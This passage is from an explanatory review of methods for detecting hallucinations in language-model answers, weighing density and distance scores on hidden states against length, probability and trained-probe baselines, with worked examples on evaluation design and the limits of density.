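The hybrid did worse than sequence probability at every answer length, and for answers longer than 24 characters it was little better than random rejection. Part of the gap may come from combining datasets. If the hybrid ranks answers relative to others in the same dataset, its scores don't capture differences in difficulty between datasets, which sequence probability can still reflect.

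### When answer length does the work

Longer answers contain more claims and so more chances for error. On RAGTruth, hallucinations appeared in 27% of the larger Llama model's responses in the shortest fifth by length and 85% of those in the longest fifth. Token count alone had an AUROC of 0.75 for this model, higher than any of the 46 scores.

Some scores grow with length, so they benefit from this pattern. Sequence probability usually falls as an answer gets longer, while perplexity averages over the tokens, which removes most of the effect. For the larger Llama model on RAGTruth, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.63 and perplexity had 0.35. A score based on attention weights reached 0.69, but it sums contributions from every token in the prompt and the answer, and it was correlated with token count.

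To control for length, Agnimo and colleagues divided the RAGTruth responses into five groups by length. For Mistral, sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75 in every group. For both Llama models, the AUROCs were close to chance or below it. Length therefore accounts for much of what sequence probability detected in the Llama responses, but not in Mistral's.

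Length could also help explain why density scores ranked correct answers as riskier. Short answers tend to look more unusual because an average over few tokens varies more, and on RAGTruth they were also more often correct. Comparing MD among responses of similar length would test this. But length can't explain the result on long answers, where MD still scored 0.35 for the larger Llama model even though 99.45% of its responses stopped at the 256-token limit and so had the same length.

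### How much hidden states add

A score that does poorly alone can still be useful if it catches errors that other signals miss. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li and colleagues found that hidden states added little to a strong baseline, but they trained classifiers on labelled answers rather than computing density scores.

They used two cybersecurity tasks. In the open-ended one, a model had to supply identifiers for attack techniques or software weaknesses, and a response was wrong if it included an identifier that doesn't exist. The other task used multiple-choice questions. The baseline combined the following information:

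- the identifiers or option the model gave
- the format and length of the response
- the text of the response
- token probabilities, agreement among samples and, for the open-ended task, the model's stated confidence
- the prompt

The researchers trained one classifier on each kind of information and another to combine their scores. They then added a classifier based on hidden states. The table gives the AUROCs; its multiple-choice baseline includes the full response.

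| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 |
| Open-ended, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 |
| Multiple-choice, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8221 | 0.8292 | 0.8498 |
| Multiple-choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 |

On the open-ended task, Qwen's hidden states gave a high AUROC of 0.94, but a classifier that saw only the identifiers reached 0.98. The training and test sets could share identifiers, so this classifier could learn which ones were fake. Adding hidden states to the full baseline barely raised the AUROC for either model.

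Adding hidden states produced larger gains on the multiple-choice task, but the baseline was also further from a perfect AUROC there. For Llama, hidden states closed about 14% of that gap on the open-ended task and 17% on the multiple-choice task, so the two gains were more similar in relative terms than in absolute terms.

The gain from hidden states also depends on the strength of the baseline. For Llama on multiple-choice questions, hidden states appeared to add 0.060 before the researchers included the full response in the baseline, and 0.039 afterward. A density score makes less use of the same hidden states than a classifier trained on labels, so it would probably add even less, though only a direct test could confirm this.

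### What a fair test would need

Researchers should first divide the data into three parts: one for the reference answers, one for choosing settings such as the layer, and one only for testing. All answers to the same prompt should go in the same part. Otherwise, a test answer could look familiar just because the reference includes another answer to that prompt. The reference also needs many more answers than the vectors have dimensions, unless researchers reduce the dimensions first.

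Evaluations should report results separately for each domain, because a detector that only recognises the domain can get a high pooled AUROC. Within each domain, the baselines should include token count, sequence probability and perplexity. Comparing answers of similar length would show whether distance detects anything beyond length.

To measure what distance adds, researchers can train a simple classifier on the baselines, with and without distance, and compare the two versions on the same test answers. They can then repeatedly sample these answers at random, with replacement, to estimate how much the difference could vary by chance. Li and colleagues drew 20,000 such samples, keeping all responses to the same prompt together.

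Testing on a new kind of dataset is important because rankings of detectors transfer poorly between datasets. For a given model, Agnimo and colleagues found an average Kendall's tau of only 0.09 to 0.13 between the rankings on different datasets, so a score that beat another on one dataset had only about a 55% chance of beating it on the next. Rankings transferred better between models on the same dataset, with a tau of 0.71 for long answers and 0.66 for short ones, but only 0.34 on RAGTruth and 0.30 for invented entities.

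Finally, researchers need to check what their labels measure. The LongWiki grade combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, up to a target of 32. If an answer makes m claims and s of them are supported, with s no higher than 32, its grade is

F = 2s / (m + 32)

An answer counts as an error if its F is below 0.5. An answer with only ten claims, all supported, has an F of 20 / 42, or 0.48, so it counts as an error even though it is entirely accurate. On average, Wikipedia supported 42% of the claims in the larger Llama model's answers and 37% in the smaller model's. The larger model still had the higher error rate, 86% compared with 74%, because it made only about half as many claims.

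Changing the judge can alter many error labels while hardly affecting how the detectors rank. When Agnimo and colleagues replaced the Llama judge with a Qwen model, the two judges agreed on whether Mistral's long answers were errors only 72% of the time. The rankings of the 46 scores remained similar, with correlations of at least 0.906 for every dataset and model they checked. Similar rankings don't show that the labels are right, since both judges could make the same mistakes.

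Even a well-designed test of small models may not predict results for larger ones. The largest model with a density score in either comparison had 13 billion parameters. Agnimo and colleagues used three models, all from 2023, because they needed models whose responses already had human labels in RAGTruth. They say that larger and more recent models could strengthen the analysis.

### What access each method requires

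| Method | Access to the model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | Text | Several extra answers, and often a separate model to compare meanings |
| Stated confidence | Text | A suitable prompt, sometimes a second question |
| Sequence probability and perplexity | Probabilities of the chosen tokens | None |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Probabilities of the likeliest tokens | A separate model to compare meanings |
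| Attention-based score | Attention weights | None |
| Density scores | Hidden states | Reference answers, plus background text for RMD |
| Trained probes | Hidden states | Labelled answers |

The websites and programming interfaces of closed models usually return only text and sometimes token probabilities, so users can't calculate density scores even with suitable reference data, although the company that runs the model could.

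Methods that need only text often work better than density scores. Vashurin and colleagues tested such methods on GPT-4o mini and two open models, and measuring agreement among sampled answers worked best on average. Asking the model to state its confidence worked better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

A user could also run a closed model's answer through an open model and measure distance in the open model's hidden states. Vashurin and colleagues object to a similar shortcut with token probabilities because the second model might never have generated that text, which biases the results. Distance would have the same weakness, since it would measure how unusual the answer is for the open model rather than for the closed model that generated it.

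## Why can a typical answer be false and an unusual one true?

Density doesn't depend on whether an answer matches the world, so typical and atypical answers can each be true or false.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Paris is the capital of France | Cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis |
| Atypical | The birthday of a little-known person, printed once in an obituary | An account of Friedrich Nietzsche meeting James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born |

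A density-based detector should correctly accept the statement about Paris and flag the meeting with Watt. But it would also tend to accept the false claim about knuckles and flag the true statement about the birthday. Its value depends on how often it makes these two kinds of mistake.

### Misconceptions repeated in the training text

GPT-3 made the claim about knuckles when Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested it in *TruthfulQA*. They call such answers imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that have a high likelihood under the training distribution, so training rewards a model for producing them.

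The test has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, written so that some people would answer them falsely. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged helpful answers, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 produced the answer "You smash a mirror", while the largest produced a prediction of seven years of bad luck.

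A larger model fits its training text better, so it should also reproduce common errors better. Larger models did improve on similarly worded questions that involved no misconception, which supports this explanation over one based on odd wording. The evidence is still indirect, and the test was deliberately hard for GPT-3, because Lin and colleagues selected 437 of the questions by discarding any that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly.

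These scores describe models from 2021. Kalai and colleagues note that the later training that turns a base model into an assistant reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A density-based detector still has a problem if its reference data contain such misconceptions. This may explain why Vazhentsev and colleagues saw one of their largest gains on TruthfulQA when they removed the model's wrong answers from the reference data.

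### When a common association overrides a rarer one

A false answer can be typical even if no document states it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, asked a Qwen model to name a very famous African researcher in machine learning. It named Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian born in France. He fits most of the description, but the model gave too little weight to the word "African".

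To study this, the researchers trained models from scratch on artificial statements. The statements came in two groups that shared most of their tokens, but each group had its own distinguishing tokens, x_a or x_b, and its own correct continuation, Y_a or Y_b. Group A was more common. The relative error rate compares how often the model gives the common continuation when it is wrong with how often it gives it when it is right:

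R = p(Y_a | shared tokens, x_b) / p(Y_a | shared tokens, x_a)

If P is the number of statements in group A for each one in group B, the results followed

R = α log(P / P_c)

where α and P_c are constants. Going from a ratio of 2:1 to 10:1 therefore adds as much to the error rate as going from 10:1 to 50:1. Errors also became more common as the shared tokens made up more of the statement. None of the training statements was false, so a model doesn't need to read misinformation to make this kind of error. The fitted trends also predicted error rates for models fine-tuned on natural-language tasks, with an average relative error of 8%.

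The error rate predicted by the formula depends on the ratio between the two groups, not on how rare the overshadowed fact is. A fact with 1,000 mentions overshadowed by one with 100,000 has the same predicted error rate as a fact with 10 mentions overshadowed by one with 1,000. A detector that flags only scarce data would miss the first case. The error rate also rose with model size, but this may be specific to the artificial data, since larger models generally answer more factual questions correctly.

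Zhang and colleagues look for overshadowing by masking a word in the prompt X to get a new prompt X′, and comparing the probability of each possible next token y:

log [p(y | X) / p(y | X′)]

If masking "African" leaves "Bengio" just as probable, the score is near zero, which suggests that the word had little influence on the answer. The method uses these comparisons to choose tokens that depend more on the neglected word. On a test that asks for familiar proverbs with unfamiliar endings, it raised a Llama 2 model's share of exact matches from 28.8% to 41.9%. The method checks whether the answer depends on the words in the question, which a density score doesn't measure.

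### Confident errors about facts the model knows

Models sometimes give wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model got right in its default answer and in five random samples. They then asked the same questions after a harmless introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and looked for answers that were now wrong.

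They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and the agreement in meaning among sampled answers. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. For example, a Mistral model named J.K. Rowling as the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban* with a probability of 0.99.

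On trivia questions with the child's introduction, the base Mistral model got 18,916 right and 691 wrong. About a fifth of the wrong answers were confident, so the model was confident but wrong on roughly 0.7% of the questions. The labels also contain mistakes. At least two of the six confident errors printed in the paper are defensible answers. One gives "species richness" as the measure of the number of species in an area, and another names the actress who played the mother in the remake of *Lost in Space* instead of the original.

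In the follow-up paper *HACK* (2025), Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues sorted errors by whether the model had the relevant knowledge and whether it was certain. To check the first distinction, they adjusted the model's hidden states in a way that should help only if the model has the knowledge. This reduced errors by up to 22% where the model seemed to have the knowledge and by less than 8% where it didn't. Errors the model made confidently despite having the knowledge again made up a substantial share, from 9% to 43%.

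Neither study measured density. An answer with a probability of 0.99 could still have unusual hidden states, so these results directly show only that probability and agreement miss some errors. In the follow-up, a probe trained on confident errors did 1% to 5% better than general methods at preventing them. The hidden states therefore contain some information about these errors, but the probe had to be trained on labels to detect it.

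### Tracing false answers to the training text

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, searched large text collections for the origins of false answers. They distinguish three cases:

- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the training text.
- **Type B:** a false statement was in the training text, or a true one that the model took out of context.
- **Type C:** neither was there.

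An error can be both Type A and Type B if the training text contains both versions. A density-based detector is most likely to catch Type C errors, because nothing in the training text resembles the claim.

The proportions varied greatly by task. When models wrote Python programs, between 38% and 72% of the non-existent software packages they tried to import appeared in the text collections. Some were names of files in someone's own project, and others were names of functions within another package. Of the eight models, only OLMo had publicly available training data, and its figure was 38%. For the others, the researchers searched public collections that may resemble the real training data.

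However, some of these package names weren't really wrong. The researchers looked up each imported name in Python's official package index, which can list a package under a different name. For example, programs import "rest_framework", but the index lists it as "djangorestframework". The 72% is also only 21 of 29 names.

In *HALoGEN*, when Llama models gave a wrong answer about where a US senator studied, the correct answer was often in the text collection searched for those models. For invented meetings between historical figures, the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the claims probably had no basis in the training text. *HALoGEN* didn't compute density scores, but its results suggest that a detector's success would depend heavily on the kind of question.

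Of 100 false statements in summaries by the better models, 83 misrepresented information in the source document and 17 added information from outside it. A common error was naming the wrong person or thing. A summary with this error can use almost the same words as an accurate one, so measuring the distance between averaged vectors may barely distinguish them.

### True answers that look unusual

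Rare facts are the most obvious source of false alarms. Models make more errors on them but still get many right, and a detector that flags every obscure name will also flag those correct answers. Density may also fail to separate the right answer from wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, and it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, so all three were wrong, but an autumn date would look no more typical than these.

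A true answer can also look unusual because the fact is new. A model whose training data end before the 2024 Summer Olympics may correctly state, based on a supplied document, that Paris hosted them. If the reference data are equally old, the outdated answer that Tokyo was the latest Summer host may look more typical. The same applies to a newly discovered species or a change in medical advice. Updating the reference data would help, but only after enough text about the new fact exists.

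Unusual wording can also make a correct answer atypical. If a user asks for the proverb "Actions speak louder than words" with "thoughts" as the last word, the right answer is a phrase that few people have written. A true statement in Catalan is unusual among Spanish reference texts, although its Spanish translation may be ordinary. Poetry, slang and technical notation can have the same effect. Adding more styles to the reference texts should reduce these false alarms, but it also makes false statements in unusual styles harder to detect.

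### Is a hallucination unusual for the model that produced it?

One theoretical argument against using density to detect hallucinations is that a model generates them in the same way as its correct answers. If the reference data are the model's own unfiltered answers, right and wrong answers both come from the reference distribution, so the wrong ones need not fall in its low-density regions.

Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, and a detector flags the 10% of answers with the lowest density. The shares of wrong and right answers it flags must satisfy

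0.2 × share of wrong flagged + 0.8 × share of right flagged = 0.1

The detector could flag 10% of both the wrong and the right answers, or 30% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, or none of the wrong ones and 12.5% of the right ones. So wrong answers aren't guaranteed to be less typical than right ones, though they may be in practice. When a model answers one question repeatedly and most of its answers are wrong, the right answers are the less typical ones.

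A result from Kalai and colleagues shows why a model's own errors are especially hard to detect. They turn a language model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong answers. They then test it on an equal mix of true statements and randomly chosen false ones. If it misclassifies a share m of these, then

error rate of the model ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

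where V is the number of valid responses and δ measures miscalibration. If the last two terms are negligible and the model errs 10% of the time, m can be at most 5%. A well-calibrated model that rarely errs must therefore be good at rejecting random falsehoods.

But a model's errors aren't random. Suppose it has narrowed someone's birthday down to three dates, one of them right, and gives each a probability of one third. There are 364 wrong dates, so the classifier accepts any date with a probability above 1/364. It accepts the three candidates and rejects the other 362 wrong dates, or 99.5% of them all. Yet two thirds of the model's answers are wrong, and the classifier accepts every wrong answer. The theorem is about probability, not the density of hidden states, but this example shows how a detector can do very well on artificial falsehoods and fail on the ones a model generates.

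The argument is weaker if the reference contains only correct answers, because wrong answers then come from a different distribution. The two distributions may still overlap almost completely, though.

### Density depends on the coordinates

A second argument is mathematical. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that density changes when the same data are described in different coordinates. In one dimension, if z = f(x) for an invertible function f, then

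p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together.

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so values near 1 are the most typical. Squaring every value loses no information, because anyone can recover x from x². The same is true of raising it to the fourth power. But the densities change:

| Value of x | Density of x | Density of x² | Density of x⁴ |
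|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

In the original coordinates, the data is nine times as dense at 0.9 as at 0.1. Squaring the values makes the density equal everywhere. Raising them to the fourth power instead makes the data about 80 times as dense at the point that was originally 0.1 as at the point that was originally 0.9, because the range from 0 to 0.1, which holds 1% of the data, shrinks to the range from 0 to 0.0001. Each point still represents the same case after either change.

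Le Lan and Dinh prove that for almost any ranking of the points, some invertible change of coordinates makes the exact density follow that ranking. In two or more dimensions, such a change can swap the densities of a typical and an atypical point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. More data or a better density model wouldn't help, because the problem exists even when the density is known perfectly.

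Stretching or rotating the vector space does not change Mahalanobis distances if the Gaussian is fitted again afterward. When a developer replaces every vector h with Ah + b, where A is an invertible matrix, and refits the Gaussian, the covariance matrix changes from Σ to AΣAᵀ and all the scores stay the same. But a language model's layers also apply non-linear functions, which can change the ranking of texts by distance. This is one reason why the same text may look typical at one layer and atypical at another.

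A ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because a change of coordinates divides both by the same amount. If the background in the example is uniform, with density 1, the ratio is 2x. Raising x to the fourth power changes the background density to 1/(4x³) and the data density to 1/(2x²), so the ratio is still 2x. Relative Mahalanobis distance uses the same idea, though its fitted Gaussians only approximate the true densities. The developer also has to choose the background, which means guessing what unusual data look like. Ordinary density scoring relies on such a guess too, because it implicitly uses a uniform background in whatever coordinates it works in.

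Training shapes hidden states to predict text, so they are not an arbitrary choice of coordinates, and this training may tend to place false answers in sparse regions. The mathematics shows only that "low density" is defined relative to a representation, so any such tendency would be a fact about a particular model and layer, and researchers have to test for it.

A better density model can be a worse detector. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues consider familiar data with mean 0 and unfamiliar data with mean 2, both with variance 1. The exact density of the familiar data treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although points near −2 are almost always familiar. Using this density to separate the two groups gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left treats points as more unusual the further right they are, and would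 reach 0.92.

They found something similar with features from an image classifier. Detection of unfamiliar images steadily improved as they replaced the estimated covariance matrices with ones that fit the data worse.

### Unusual features and unfamiliar inputs

Li and colleagues also argue that unusual features are a poor guide to whether an input comes from another source. Their classifier for airplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate on those categories but gave an AUROC of only 0.537 for detecting dogs, so poor training doesn't explain the failure.

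To find out how much of the difficulty lies in the features themselves, Li and colleagues trained what they call an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector wouldn't have. They applied it to the features of four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and tested it on new images. On the harder sets of unfamiliar images, even the oracle couldn't fully separate the two groups. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong because a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

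Mahalanobis distance did worse than the oracle, partly because it uses every direction in the feature space. When the researchers used the unfamiliar images to choose how many directions to keep, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of images made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar data will look like can't choose them in advance.

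This second problem probably carries over to text. Suppose hidden states have 4,096 independent directions, each with a variance of 1, and wrong answers differ from right ones by four standard deviations along a single direction. A probe that has learned this direction has an AUROC of 0.998. Squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squared displacements in all 4,096 directions. For right answers, this sum averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91, and a wrong answer adds only 16 to that average, so distance has an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe can therefore find errors that distance misses, even when the hidden states clearly separate right answers from wrong ones.

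The problem with dogs and cats may apply less to language models, which have to predict many kinds of text and so need a much wider range of features than a classifier with three categories. In the experiments on summaries, distance was a good way to detect unfamiliar documents. Li and colleagues' own test on text used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples also accepted more than 92% of the examples from each of two other datasets. But that test used scores based on the model's predicted probabilities, so it provides little evidence about feature distance.

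Even when a detector correctly identifies text from a different source than the training data, the model's output may not be false. In the translation experiments, for example, a perfect OOD detector would have flagged the legal texts, which the model translated best.

### The case for measuring epistemic uncertainty

Researchers who use density can reply that distance is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which an answer's probability can miss, so they don't need every unusual answer to be false. Mukhoti and colleagues made this case for image classifiers, and Ren and colleagues combined distance with perplexity for the same reason.

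A simple example shows the difference. Suppose two equally good models could have resulted from the same training data, and we average their predictions. If one is certain the answer is A and the other is certain it is B, the average gives each a probability of one half. If both models think A and B are equally likely, the average is the same. The first case is a lack of knowledge, which more data could settle, while the second is ambiguity. The standard formula separates them:

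entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement between the models

The total is one bit in both cases, but it comes entirely from disagreement in the first and entirely from the models' own entropy in the second. The averaged probability alone doesn't distinguish the two. It can also be misleadingly high, because a single model may extrapolate confidently to a region where it had no data. If density is low in that region, a distance score can still warn of this.

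Li and colleagues reject this defence. As training data grow, fewer models remain consistent with them, so the disagreement between models shrinks. With unlimited data it would vanish, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In their experiment with an image classifier, methods based on this disagreement became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the training set grew. But the objection applies to disagreement more than to density, because collecting more photographs of cats doesn't raise the density in a region that contains no cats.

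The more serious limit of using distance to detect hallucinations is that many errors don't come from a lack of data. More text that repeats a misconception would make a model more certain of it, and a common association can override a fact that the model has seen many times. The case for using distance is strongest for errors caused by missing knowledge. The best evidence there is that adding distances to sequence probability improved detection in some tests. However, those distances relied on labelled correct answers, and the basic density scores did poorly in the large comparisons.

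### How many flagged answers would be wrong?

Even if wrong answers are less typical on average, most of the answers a detector flags may be right. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 20% of them are wrong. A detector flags 30% of the wrong answers (60) and 20% of the right ones (160).

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as atypical | 60 | 160 | 220 |
| Not flagged | 140 | 640 | 780 |
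| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 220 flagged answers, 60 are wrong, or 27%. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

P(wrong | flagged) = (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.27

A flagged answer therefore has a 27% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% for all answers and 18% for unflagged ones. Withholding all the flagged answers would raise accuracy from 80% to 82%, but 160 right answers would be withheld too.

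The result also depends on how often the model is wrong. If the model were wrong 5% of the time, about 7% of the answers flagged by the same detector would be wrong. If the model were wrong 20% of the time, the detector would have to flag wrong answers at four times the rate of right ones, instead of one and a half times, for half the flagged answers to be wrong.
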